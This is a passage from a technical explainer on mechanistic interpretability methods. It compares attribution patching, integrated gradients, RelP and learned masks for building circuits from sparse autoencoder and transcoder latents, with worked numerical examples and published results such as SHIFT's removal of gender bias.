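Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one end with the average slope along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it in 2017 for attributing a network's output to its inputs, and Marks and colleagues apply it to latents. With $N$ steps the estimate is

$$(f' - f)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} q'\!\left(f' + \tfrac{k}{N}(f - f')\right)$$

In the example, the slope of the preactivation is 0.6 while the upstream activation is between 0 and 1, and 1.0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 0.8, which multiplied by 2 gives the correct 1.6. A finite number of steps approximates this. The formula with $N = 10$ gives 1.52, because six of its ten points fall where the software uses the lower slope. Ten points at the middle of each step would give exactly 1.6. The same method applied to the downstream activation converges to the correct 1.5, since the slope is zero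 for the first twelfth of the path, where the latent is off.

Using $N$ steps takes $N$ times as many gradient computations, and Marks and colleagues note that the same computation can't be used for two nodes when one is downstream of the other. The number of computations therefore grows with the number of layers as well as with $N$. Moving all the latents of a layer along the path together saves time, but each gradient is then taken at a point where the other latents have changed too. Giving every component its own path avoids this but soon requires a great deal of computation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the computation for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model at about 25 GPU-days per task with ten steps.

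EAP-IG, a variant that Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, moves the prompt's embeddings along the path instead of the internal activations. This takes less compute because one set of $N$ runs is enough for the whole network. But an internal activation doesn't necessarily move in equal steps when the embeddings do, so its average slope times its total change is no longer exact, even with many steps.

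Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, object to using a straight path. For one edge in a GPT-2 model, they found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so many of the samples fell where the output barely changed. EAP-GP instead chooses each step to bring the model's output closer to its output with the replacement activation. Across six datasets, its circuits were up to 17.7 per cent more faithful than those of earlier gradient methods. This shows that EAP-GP chooses edges better, which is not quite the same as estimating their effects better. Sampling a flat stretch is not an error if the output really is flat there. In the example, the flat twelfth accounts for the difference between the correct answer for the activation, 1.5, and the answer for the preactivation, 1.6. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the total change even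 though its path is not straight, so its scores are not guaranteed to converge to the true effect.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance propagation still uses a single backward pass but changes the rules for passing the gradient through nonlinear parts. The idea comes from a 2015 method for explaining classifiers. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) applied it to patching by multiplying the change in activation by a propagation coefficient instead of the gradient.

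$$q(f') - q(f) \approx (f' - f)\,\rho$$

Automatic differentiation returns the coefficient $\rho$ if we treat three quantities as constants. These are the attention patterns, the denominators in normalisation layers, and the number $\Phi(z)$, between 0 and 1, by which an activation function such as GELU multiplies its input $z$. In models whose MLP layers multiply two signals together, RelP also halves the gradient through the product, because ordinary gradient times input counts the product twice when both signals depend on the same input. For signals with values 3 and 2, the ordinary method returns 12 instead of 6.

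The rule for GELU replaces the tangent of the curve with the line from the current point to the origin. At $z = 1$, GELU has the value 0.84 and the slope 1.08. Reducing $z$ to zero therefore lowers the output by 0.84. The frozen multiplier predicts this change exactly, while the gradient predicts 1.08. But the rule is exact only when the neuron's input ends at zero. In the two-dimensional example, removing the latent takes the neuron's input from 1 to −1. With ReLU, the frozen multiplier equals the ordinary slope, so RelP gives 2.0, no better than gradient times activation.

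The table lists the costs when the target is one output score, along with each method's estimate for removing the latent in the example.

| Method | Estimated fall in preactivation | Cost of scoring all latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2.0 | one forward pass, one backward |
| Attribution patching | 2.0 (with $f' = 0$) | two forward passes, one backward |
| Integrated gradients, $N = 10$ | 1.52 | ten forward and backward passes for each layer of latents |
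| RelP | 2.0 | two forward passes, one backward |
| Intervention | 1.6 (exact) | one partial forward pass per latent |

If the target is a latent, the backward passes have to be repeated for every target. Ten-step integrated gradients would increase the number of backward passes for one pair of layers from 1,400 to 14,000 on the 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out when one token has nearly all the weight. Suppose a head compares two tokens, and the first leads by a score of 6. The first token's weight is 0.998, and the slope there is only 0.0025. If removing a latent lowers the lead by 8, the gradient predicts that the weight will drop by 0.02, but it actually falls to 0.12. This error can give components that matter scores near zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many of these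 false negatives among the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention pattern. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and uses gradients only after that point. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Thresholds cause false negatives too. If the plural-verb latent $v$ is inactive on "The teacher", its activation has zero gradient there, so attribution patching from that prompt estimates zero effect for the plural-noun latent $u$. A JumpReLU threshold is worse because the activation jumps at the threshold. If a preactivation falls from 0.6 to 0.4 past a threshold of 0.5, the activation falls from 0.6 to 0. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, and integrated gradients predicts 0.1 because it adds up the slopes on either side of the threshold but omits the jump. As with TopK,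 it is safer to estimate the change in the preactivation and then apply the threshold.

Normalisation causes the largest errors when a latent accounts for much of the stream. For example, suppose a layer rescales the stream $(3, 4)$ to length 1, giving $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing a latent that wrote the 3 changes the result to $(0, 1)$. The first component falls by 0.6, but the full gradient predicts a fall of 0.38. Treating the length as constant gives the correct 0.6, but does not predict the second component's rise from 0.8 to 1, because the latent wrote nothing to that component. In practice, this leads to underestimates for large pieces of the residual stream.

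A gradient estimate can also miss an effect when a latent's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a latent raises a score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate is 0. Kramár and colleagues call such false negatives brittle, because a small error in one route hides the whole effect. In two of the worst cases they repaired, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total. Their remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It needs an extra backward pass for each layer and loses the sign of the effect.

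### How accurate the estimates are for latents

Marks and colleagues compared the exact and estimated effects of latents and reconstruction errors on Pythia-70M's output, using 30 prompts in which a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated the effects for the MLP in layer 0 and the residual stream in early layers. Integrated gradients with $N = 10$ was significantly more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits.

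These exceptions fit the causes of error above. Early in the network, the residual stream holds little besides the embedding, so a single latent can make up much of the stream vector's length, and the latent's effect has to pass through every later nonlinearity. The layer-0 MLP works as an extension of the embedding, as Nanda had already noticed in GPT-2 small, so changing its output is rather like swapping the input word.

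Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents at each of two layers of GPT-2 small, on 50 prompts where the model has to name the recipient in a sentence such as "Mary gave a drink to". The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. This is strong evidence that one gradient is often enough, at least for estimating a single latent's effect on the output. However, a few large effects can dominate a correlation, and the test did not cover edges between latents, where the downstream latent's threshold adds another error.

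Attribution patching did much worse on whole attention heads. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most important components was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. A head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. Patching a head usually changes the stream much more than patching one latent, which probably explains most of the difference.

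Zhang and Wang trace these errors mainly to curvature in the layers after the patched component. In the notation above, they add the next term of the Taylor series, for the cost of one more backward pass:

$$(f' - f)\,q'(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}(f' - f)^2\,q''(f)$$

This correction lowered the mean error for latents by 81 to 86 per cent. For heads in Llama-3.1-8B on the recipient task, the error fell from 19.8 to 8.4 per cent, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 3.5 per cent. But in Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. The correction also assumes a smooth function. In the two-dimensional example, the second derivative is zero on either side of the bend, so the corrected estimate is still 2.0.

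The ratio of the second term to the first can help identify inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large.

A few exact interventions can help correct the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, add the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate, and use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the mean error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using all the exact measurements on the largest estimates. A component's errors also recur across prompts of the same task. For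 average effects on a factual-recall task, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error. They tested heads and neurons, so it is an open question whether the errors of latents follow the same pattern.

### Integrated gradients against RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that RelP's largest gain over attribution patching was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large. On 100 pairs of prompts for the recipient task, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Gains were smaller for attention outputs. They also repeated the experiment of Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement, using the same autoencoders. RelP needed only one backward pass to find circuits about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients.

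Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the same comparison on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by each method on 300 prompt pairs, kept the top ones, set all others to their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. RelP beat ten-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, but its advantage was slight for autoencoders on MLP outputs and absent for residual-stream autoencoders. They explain RelP's success partly by the halving rule, which keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer without any averaging.

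Arora and colleagues also scored edges, but only between neurons. For these edges, RelP gave more faithful circuits than a version of integrated gradients that interpolates the inputs.

RelP's advantage shrinks for coarser components. On a public benchmark for circuits of attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and ordinary attribution patching between components both had an average error score of 0.08 for Llama 3.1, while two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16. Changing the backward pass does not always help. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, another method that changes it, and found that it estimated the effects of individual heads worse than attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks, although GIM is meant for finding faithful circuits. For latents in the residual stream, integrated gradients still looks like the safer choice when the model is small enough to make it practical.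 RelP is a reasonable default for MLP outputs in large models.

### Association scores and intervention effects

Many researchers choose latents by how closely their activations track a behaviour across prompts, without using gradients. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares such scores with the effects of interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that an association method ranks first barely changes this probability. Removing the latent it ranks 23rd raises the probability to 0.403, and the gradient closely predicts both results.

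To compare the two kinds of evidence on one scale, the paper fits a linear regression, called a probe, that predicts the output from a latent's activation at the last token. The probe implies some change $\rho_{\text{probe}}$ for any given intervention. The gradient estimate is the average over prompts of the edit $\Delta$ (the vector that the intervention adds to the activations $H$) times the gradient of the output $F$:

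$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

For latents that the association method selected, the gradient estimate was typically only 3 to 5 per cent as large as the probe's coefficient. The paper proves that the gap is an exact sum of three parts:

$$\rho_{\text{probe}} - \alpha = \text{slope mismatch} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{covariance}$$

Slope mismatch occurs when a line fitted across prompts is steeper or flatter than the model's response around a single prompt. Omitted variables vary with the latent, but the intervention does not change them. For example, if two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second, a probe on the first has a slope of 1, even though changing the first has no effect on the output.

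The covariance matters for removals, where the size of the edit differs between prompts. Suppose a latent has activation 4 and gradient 0.1 on one prompt, and activation 0 and gradient 0.9 on another. Its average contribution is $(0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2$, but multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1.0$. Researchers should therefore multiply activation by gradient on each prompt, then average the products.

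When the experimenters removed single latents, the gradient predicted the correct sign of the effect in 91 to 97 per cent of cases with a nonzero effect, and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. The probe scored below chance partly because the scoring counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a real gradient effect but little or no change implied by the probe. Almost none of these latents ever fire at the last token, the only one the probe reads. Probes on activations averaged over all positions fixed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

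On every model and task, sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient score had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by the size of the probe's coefficient. They also did better than sets chosen by the more elaborate association method on three of the four models, but worse on Gemma-2-2B.

The gradient's advantage holds only for limited changes to the activations. When the experimenters moved the activations along a latent's decoder direction by as much as the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly every latent. At five times that distance, the actual slope differed from the gradient by more than half for most latents.

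## Building a circuit from autoencoder latents

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to reduce many thousands of estimated effects to a graph small enough to read. In a March 2024 preprint, Marks and colleagues set out the standard procedure for doing this with sparse autoencoders. Their 2025 ICLR version adds a larger model and computes the edges differently.

### Choosing the nodes

The procedure needs a model, a set of trained autoencoders, a set of prompts and a score $m$ that depends on the model's output. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the embeddings and three on each layer, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Every latent at every token position is a candidate node, and so is every reconstruction error. The graph is built in four steps:

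1. Run the model on both prompts of a pair and store the activation of every latent and error.
2. Backpropagate from $m$ and estimate each node's indirect effect, using integrated gradients with ten steps.
3. Average each node's effect over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average is larger in absolute value than a node threshold $T_N$.
4. Estimate the effect of each edge between the remaining nodes, average again, and keep the edges above an edge threshold $T_E$.

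How to average a latent's effects depends on the prompts. If they all follow one template, such as "The athlete that the managers like", the same position plays the same role in every prompt. Marks and colleagues then treat a latent at the subject and the same latent at the last word as two nodes. Ordinary text has no such alignment, so they add up a latent's effects over all positions before averaging over examples. Each latent is then a single node, and the graph doesn't show where in the text it matters.

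Averaging keeps the sign of each effect, so a latent that raises the score on half the examples and lowers it equally on the other half has an average effect of zero and drops out of the circuit. Marks and colleagues avoid this for grammatical number by defining $m$ as the preference for the verb form that fits the replacement prompt. A plural-noun latent then has a positive effect whether the replacement changes a singular subject to a plural one or the reverse.

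They chose the thresholds by hand, to keep the number of nodes manageable while still showing every type of latent involved. In Pythia-70M, they used $T_N = 0.1$ and $T_E = 0.01$ for agreement across a relative clause, and 0.2 and 0.02 for simple agreement. These values are meaningful only for the task and score they were chosen for. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead keeps a fixed percentage of the latents with nonzero scores. With its 26 residual-stream autoencoders on a Gemma model, only about 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 latents have a nonzero score on any one example, because the rest have the same activation on both prompts.

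Thresholding requires the estimates to be in roughly the right order, which is easier than getting their sizes right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an example from Syed and colleagues' work on connections between attention heads and MLP layers. On a task about completing Python documentation, attribution scores explained only about 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects. Attribution patching still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time by intervention. Researchers had worked out those known circuits by hand, so the comparison is only as reliable as their work.

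### Scoring an edge

The score for an edge estimates how much the upstream latent affects the output by way of the downstream one. It multiplies three quantities:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{i \to j} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial g_j} \cdot \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i} \cdot \left(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The first factor is the gradient of the score with respect to the downstream latent. The second is the gradient of the downstream latent with respect to the upstream latent, and the third is the change in the upstream latent between the two prompts.

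In the two-dimensional example, the upstream latent has activation 2 and the latent-to-latent gradient is 1.0. Suppose the score $m$ rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the downstream latent. Removing the upstream latent then changes the score through the downstream latent by an estimated $0.5 \cdot 1.0 \cdot (-2) = -1.0$.

This formula takes both derivatives on the clean prompt, whereas the node scores average ten gradients along a path. The edge scores are therefore cruder estimates than the node scores. For example, an edge into a latent that is off on the clean prompt scores zero.

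### Subtracting the paths in between

The example has another problem once the MLP layer has its own autoencoder. The gradient of 1.0 is made up of 0.6 directly through the residual stream and 0.4 through the MLP. Suppose one MLP latent captures the layer's whole output. This latent rises by 0.5 per unit of the upstream latent, and the downstream latent rises by 0.8 per unit of the MLP latent.

The graph now has an edge from the upstream latent to the MLP latent. If the MLP latent affects the output only through the downstream latent, the gradient of $m$ with respect to it is $0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$, and the edge's score is $0.4 \cdot 0.5 \cdot (-2) = -0.4$. The edge between the two residual-stream latents has a score of −1.0, so the two scores sum to −1.4. But the estimated effect of removing the upstream latent is −1.0, so the graph counts the MLP path twice.

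In their preprint, Marks and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the product of gradients through each intermediate node $h_k$:

$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_i} - \sum_k \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial f_i}$$

In the example, this gives $1.0 - 0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.6$. The edge between the residual-stream latents then has a score of $0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot (-2) = -0.6$, and the two edges add up to −1.0, as they should. In Pythia, an edge from the residual stream to an MLP latent in the next layer needs no correction, because the attention and MLP layers run in parallel and nothing is between the two nodes.

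The remaining 0.6 is the direct term $e_j \cdot d_i$. Between any two neighbouring residual-stream layers, subtracting the intermediate latents and errors removes everything attention and the MLP contribute, leaving only this term. These direct edges can therefore only join latents at the same token position. Anything the model computes or moves between tokens must appear in edges through attention and MLP nodes.

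The correction is harder to get right in models where attention feeds the MLP. David Udell, who reimplemented the procedure for GPT-2 small, lists three indirect paths between successive residual-stream layers: through attention alone, through the MLP alone, and through attention and then the MLP. Suppose these contribute 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to a total gradient of 1.0, so the direct path contributes 0.4. The path through both layers is included in the product through the attention node (0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3) and in the product through the MLP node (0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4). Subtracting both products from the total therefore removes that path twice and leaves 0.3 instead of 0.4.

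In the ICLR version of the procedure, Marks and colleagues avoid this by applying a stop-gradient to every intermediate node during the backward pass, which leaves only the gradient along the direct path. In the GPT-2 case above, this gives 0.4.

Computing an edge into a reconstruction error takes the two backward passes described earlier for vector targets. The first computes $a = \partial m / \partial \varepsilon$, and the second differentiates the scalar $a \cdot \varepsilon$. The researcher has to detach $a$ before the second pass because $a$ also depends on $f_i$, and differentiating it would add a term that does not belong in the edge.

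### Subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the procedure on four kinds of sentence in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They measured faithfulness by setting every node outside the circuit $C$ to its average value over the dataset and comparing the score with two extremes, the full model $M$ and a model with every node averaged:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

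A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the model and 0 if it performs no better than an empty circuit.

In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on new sentences. When Marks and colleagues ran the same procedure on neurons, they needed about 1,500 to account for half of the performance. In Gemma-2-2B, the larger model in the ICLR version, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Setting a few of a circuit's nodes to their average values destroyed the model's ability to choose the verb, while getting the same result with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

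The differences are large, but the comparison with neurons gives the latents an advantage, because some of the nodes in the latent circuit are reconstruction errors, each of which carries a whole vector of information. Performance fell severely when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, and less when they removed those of the attention and MLP layers. They also left the first third of the network out of the test, because early latents respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit.

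The test also doesn't measure whether the edges are correct. It switches nodes off and lets the remaining ones interact in any way the model allows, so a circuit with the right nodes would get the same score even if all its edges were wrong.

Marks and colleagues raised the node threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. In Pythia-70M, the circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have", then had 86 nodes. Some latents detect the number of the main noun, and later latents promote verbs that match it. Other latents detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and attention then moves the number information to the last word of the clause. The Gemma circuit has 223 nodes and works similarly. It also contains latents that are active throughout a plural noun phrase, except on singular nouns inside it, which is a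 simple way to keep track of the subject.

Both of these circuits have a faithfulness of only 0.21. The labelled graph that people can read therefore leaves out nearly four fifths of the performance, and reproducing most of the behaviour takes a different graph. The labelled graph may still describe the main mechanism correctly. In both models, the circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars have") shares more than 85 per cent of its latents with the circuit for relative clauses, which would be unlikely if the selection were mostly noise.

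The latents the procedure selected were also easier to understand than randomly chosen ones. Machine-learning researchers rated how understandable latents and neurons from Pythia-70M were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random latents 53, while the latents with the largest effects on the relative-clause task averaged 62. Neurons with the largest effects were rated no higher than random neurons.

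### Removing latents from a classifier

A more practical test is whether a circuit helps someone change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues devised SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming) for classifiers that have learned to rely on the wrong information. A person inspects the latents in the classifier's circuit, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and sets those to zero.

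Marks and colleagues tested the procedure on short professional biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could learn to tell the professions apart by gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession. For the Pythia classifier, the procedure reduced hundreds of thousands of latents to 67. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of these irrelevant, including one that activates on words about women and promotes "husband" and "née". For the Gemma classifier, they removed 43 of 46 latents.

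The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test data. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, and the ideal is 50%.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
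| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 80.8 | 53.7 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 95.0 | 50.6 |

SHIFT removed nearly all the dependence on gender in both models. In Gemma it also damaged the classifier, whose accuracy on its worst group, such as male nurses, was only 50 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original, biased data raised this to 92.9 per cent without bringing the bias back. In Pythia, choosing latents by human judgement worked as well as choosing the same number using labels that separate gender from profession, which SHIFT never uses.

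On Gemma, a classifier trained on how similar each biography is to 20 hand-picked words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", did better than plain SHIFT. Its accuracy was 90.2 per cent for profession and 50.1 per cent for gender. However, this method requires someone to list the relevant concepts in advance, and SHIFT with retraining was still more accurate.

This is good evidence for selecting latents by gradient, since removing random ones changed almost nothing. Like faithfulness, it is evidence only about nodes, because the person applying SHIFT looks at the texts on which each latent fires and the words it promotes, and doesn't need to know how the latents are connected.

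### Circuits without a chosen behaviour

Testing for a behavior such as subject-verb agreement requires someone to think of it first. To avoid this, Marks and colleagues collected passages where Pythia-70M predicts the next token confidently and correctly, and grouped them by similarities in the model's internal state or gradients. They then ran the procedure on each group, using zero as the replacement value and the negative log-probability of the correct token as the score. This produced thousands of circuits with almost no human involvement.

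The edges are more useful here. In one group of passages, the next word is "to" before a verb. The circuit shows two mechanisms that each raise the probability of "to" in the last layer without fully merging. One responds to words that can take an infinitive directly ("They were excited to"), and the other to objects that can come before one ("They asked us to"). In a group about continuing numbered lists, latents that recognise a repeated pattern such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3, Chapter" and latents for counting upwards together activate a latent that turns 3 into 4.

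Marks and colleagues picked these examples by inspection and describe evaluating such circuits as an open problem. The thousands of others could be much less informative.

### A replication on GPT-2 small

Udell set the higher standard of explaining why GPT-2 small makes a particular prediction on an ordinary prompt. The replication scored each latent by its activation times the gradient of the model's loss and kept the highest-scoring ones in each part of each layer. It then computed the edges between them and corrected for double counting.

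In earlier experiments on the prompt "Copyright (C", Udell had found latents that carry the same meaning from layer to layer, including a chain for words that begin with C. The gradient method passed a first check by picking out the same chain.

Udell then looked at the most influential latent for each of five prompts. A circuit that explains a prediction should end in a latent that promotes the predicted word. This happened for two prompts, "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", which GPT-2 continues with "Again" with 95 per cent probability, the top latent instead promoted capitalised transition words. For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", it promoted computer code.

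Beyond these two successes, the edges explained little. For the closing parenthesis, the strongest edges came from two latents with unclear meanings and one for casual exclamations. Two of these three latents also had some of the strongest edges for the word "question". It is hard to see how casual exclamations relate to either prediction, or why two such different predictions would share causes.

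Udell concludes that separate approximations at each layer can't be combined into a full explanation, and that circuits need units that span layers. Five prompts and one small model are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The choice of score may also explain part of the failure. Udell's score uses no second prompt for contrast, so a latent that GPT-2 needs for nearly any prediction can rank first. SHIFT had no contrast either, but it only required a person to recognise latents related to gender. Without a suitable contrast, gradients can select latents that affect the output but don't explain why the model gave that output rather than another.

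### Learning a mask over latents

Thresholding scores each node as if all the others were present, and better estimates would not fix this. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) makes this criticism of attribution patching between whole components. The same problem can arise with latents. If a latent at layer 10 has an effect of 0.5 on the score, and this effect passes through ten latents at layer 20 that carry 0.05 each, a threshold of 0.1 keeps the early latent and drops all ten later ones. The early latent then has no route to the output, so including it does not help the circuit.

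Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, choose all the latents together instead. They give each latent $i$ a mask value $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1 and run the model with the activation

$$\mu_i f_i + (1 - \mu_i)\,\bar{f}_i$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the latent's average at that token position. Training adjusts the masks so that the circuit's preference for the correct answer matches the full model's, with a penalty for using many latents, and gradually pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. In the example above, the early latent would survive only if enough of the later ones did.

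They also use far fewer autoencoders. Three per layer would mean 240 for a model with 80 layers, so they place four on the residual stream of Gemma 9B, about ten layers apart. Everything that later layers use has to pass through the stream at these points. They leave out the error nodes, partly because with them included, a worse autoencoder would put more information into its error and so appear to need fewer latents.

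The masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients for the same number of latents on subject-verb agreement, two Python tasks, and the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. The gap was small for agreement but large for the task of predicting either a value from a Python dictionary or an error message if the key is missing. Circuits from integrated gradients never recovered half of the model's performance on that task. The best result across all the tasks was a circuit with fewer than 20 latents and a faithfulness of 95 per cent.

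The dictionary circuit relied heavily on latents that detect repeated words. Caples and colleagues guessed that the model was checking only whether the name had appeared before, not whether it was a key. To test this, they wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values and looked up "Ethan", which should produce an error. Gemma gave a probability of 66 per cent to the digit 1, the start of an age, and only 8 per cent to the error message. The circuit led them to a real mistake in the model, which is stronger evidence for the circuit than a faithfulness score.

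The comparison with integrated gradients is not clear-cut, because training a mask directly optimizes the circuit's match with the model's output, which is nearly what faithfulness measures, while integrated gradients estimates something else. A mask could in principle find latents that produce the right answer but that the model doesn't use. Caples and colleagues checked this by removing the selected latents from the full model. Performance dropped to about chance, as expected if the model uses them, but circuits from integrated gradients did as well on this test and sometimes slightly better. A commenter pointed out that a similar mask had been no better than ACDC in earlier work on attention heads and MLP layers. Caples and colleagues replied that the earlier work had measured overlap with hand-made circuits, and that latents may behave differently from whole components.

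The results suggest that gradients are better at finding latents that matter individually than at choosing a small set that works together. A compromise would be to remove only the lowest-scoring latents, recompute the scores in the reduced circuit, and repeat. Caples and colleagues proposed this but did not test it.

Masks don't yet replace gradients for finding edges. The circuits in Gemma 9B are sets of latents, and the lines in their diagrams only show which way attention can carry information. With ten layers between autoencoders, the circuits also don't show where the model computed anything. In the recipient task, a name needs a latent in all four autoencoders to reach the end of the model, even if no layer in between does anything with it.

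A mask over edges would need one value for every candidate pair of latents, so its size grows with the square of the dictionary size, as *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Two autoencoders with 16,384 latents each have about 268 million pairs. The optimization is also non-convex, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that the outcome depends on settings such as the learning rate and the weight of the sparsity penalty. When Caples and colleagues varied that weight, however, the latents in their smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones. For edges, they suggest going back to gradients, possibly combined with a mask.

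## Making the edges exact with transcoders

An edge between two autoencoder latents has no fixed weight if an MLP layer lies between them. The gradient passes through neurons whose slopes depend on their inputs, so in the two-dimensional example the gradient was 1.0 at $(2, 0.5)$ and 0.6 at $(0.8, 0.5)$. Transcoders remove the MLP layer from the path. If the researcher also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation, each latent's preactivation becomes an exact sum of contributions from earlier in the model.

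*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why a gradient that changes between prompts is a problem. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent. On another prompt, a latent for English surnames might activate that later latent, or the Polish surname latent might fire without affecting it. A result from one prompt may therefore not hold on others, and averaging over many prompts hides what happened on each.

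### Replacing the MLP layer

A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder but a different training target. It reads the MLP layer's input $x$ and predicts the layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder directions and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the activations:

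$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

Since a transcoder has a ReLU too, it may look as if we have only exchanged one nonlinear layer for another. But a latent that reads the MLP's output usually combines many neurons, so a path to it crosses many nonlinearities. A transcoder latent has just one, which acts after the latent has added up all its inputs. Between two transcoder latents at the same token position there is only the residual stream, and latent $i$ contributes

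$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the preactivation of a later latent $j$. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The inner product is a virtual weight, fixed once training ends.

In the two-dimensional example, a single transcoder latent can replace the neuron. Its encoder direction is $(1, 0)$, its bias is −1 and its decoder direction is $(0, 0.5)$. When the stream is $(2, 0.5)$, the latent's activation is $2 - 1 = 1$ and it writes $(0, 0.5)$, exactly what the MLP wrote. The downstream latent reads along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which gives the following incoming edges, shown with those for the second input for comparison.

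| Source | Weight | Edge at $(2, 0.5)$ | Edge at $(0.8, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream latent | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Transcoder latent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Rest of the stream, $(0, 0.5)$ | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bias | – | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Preactivation | – | 1.5 | 0.38 |

Both totals match the model, and the weights are the same in both columns.

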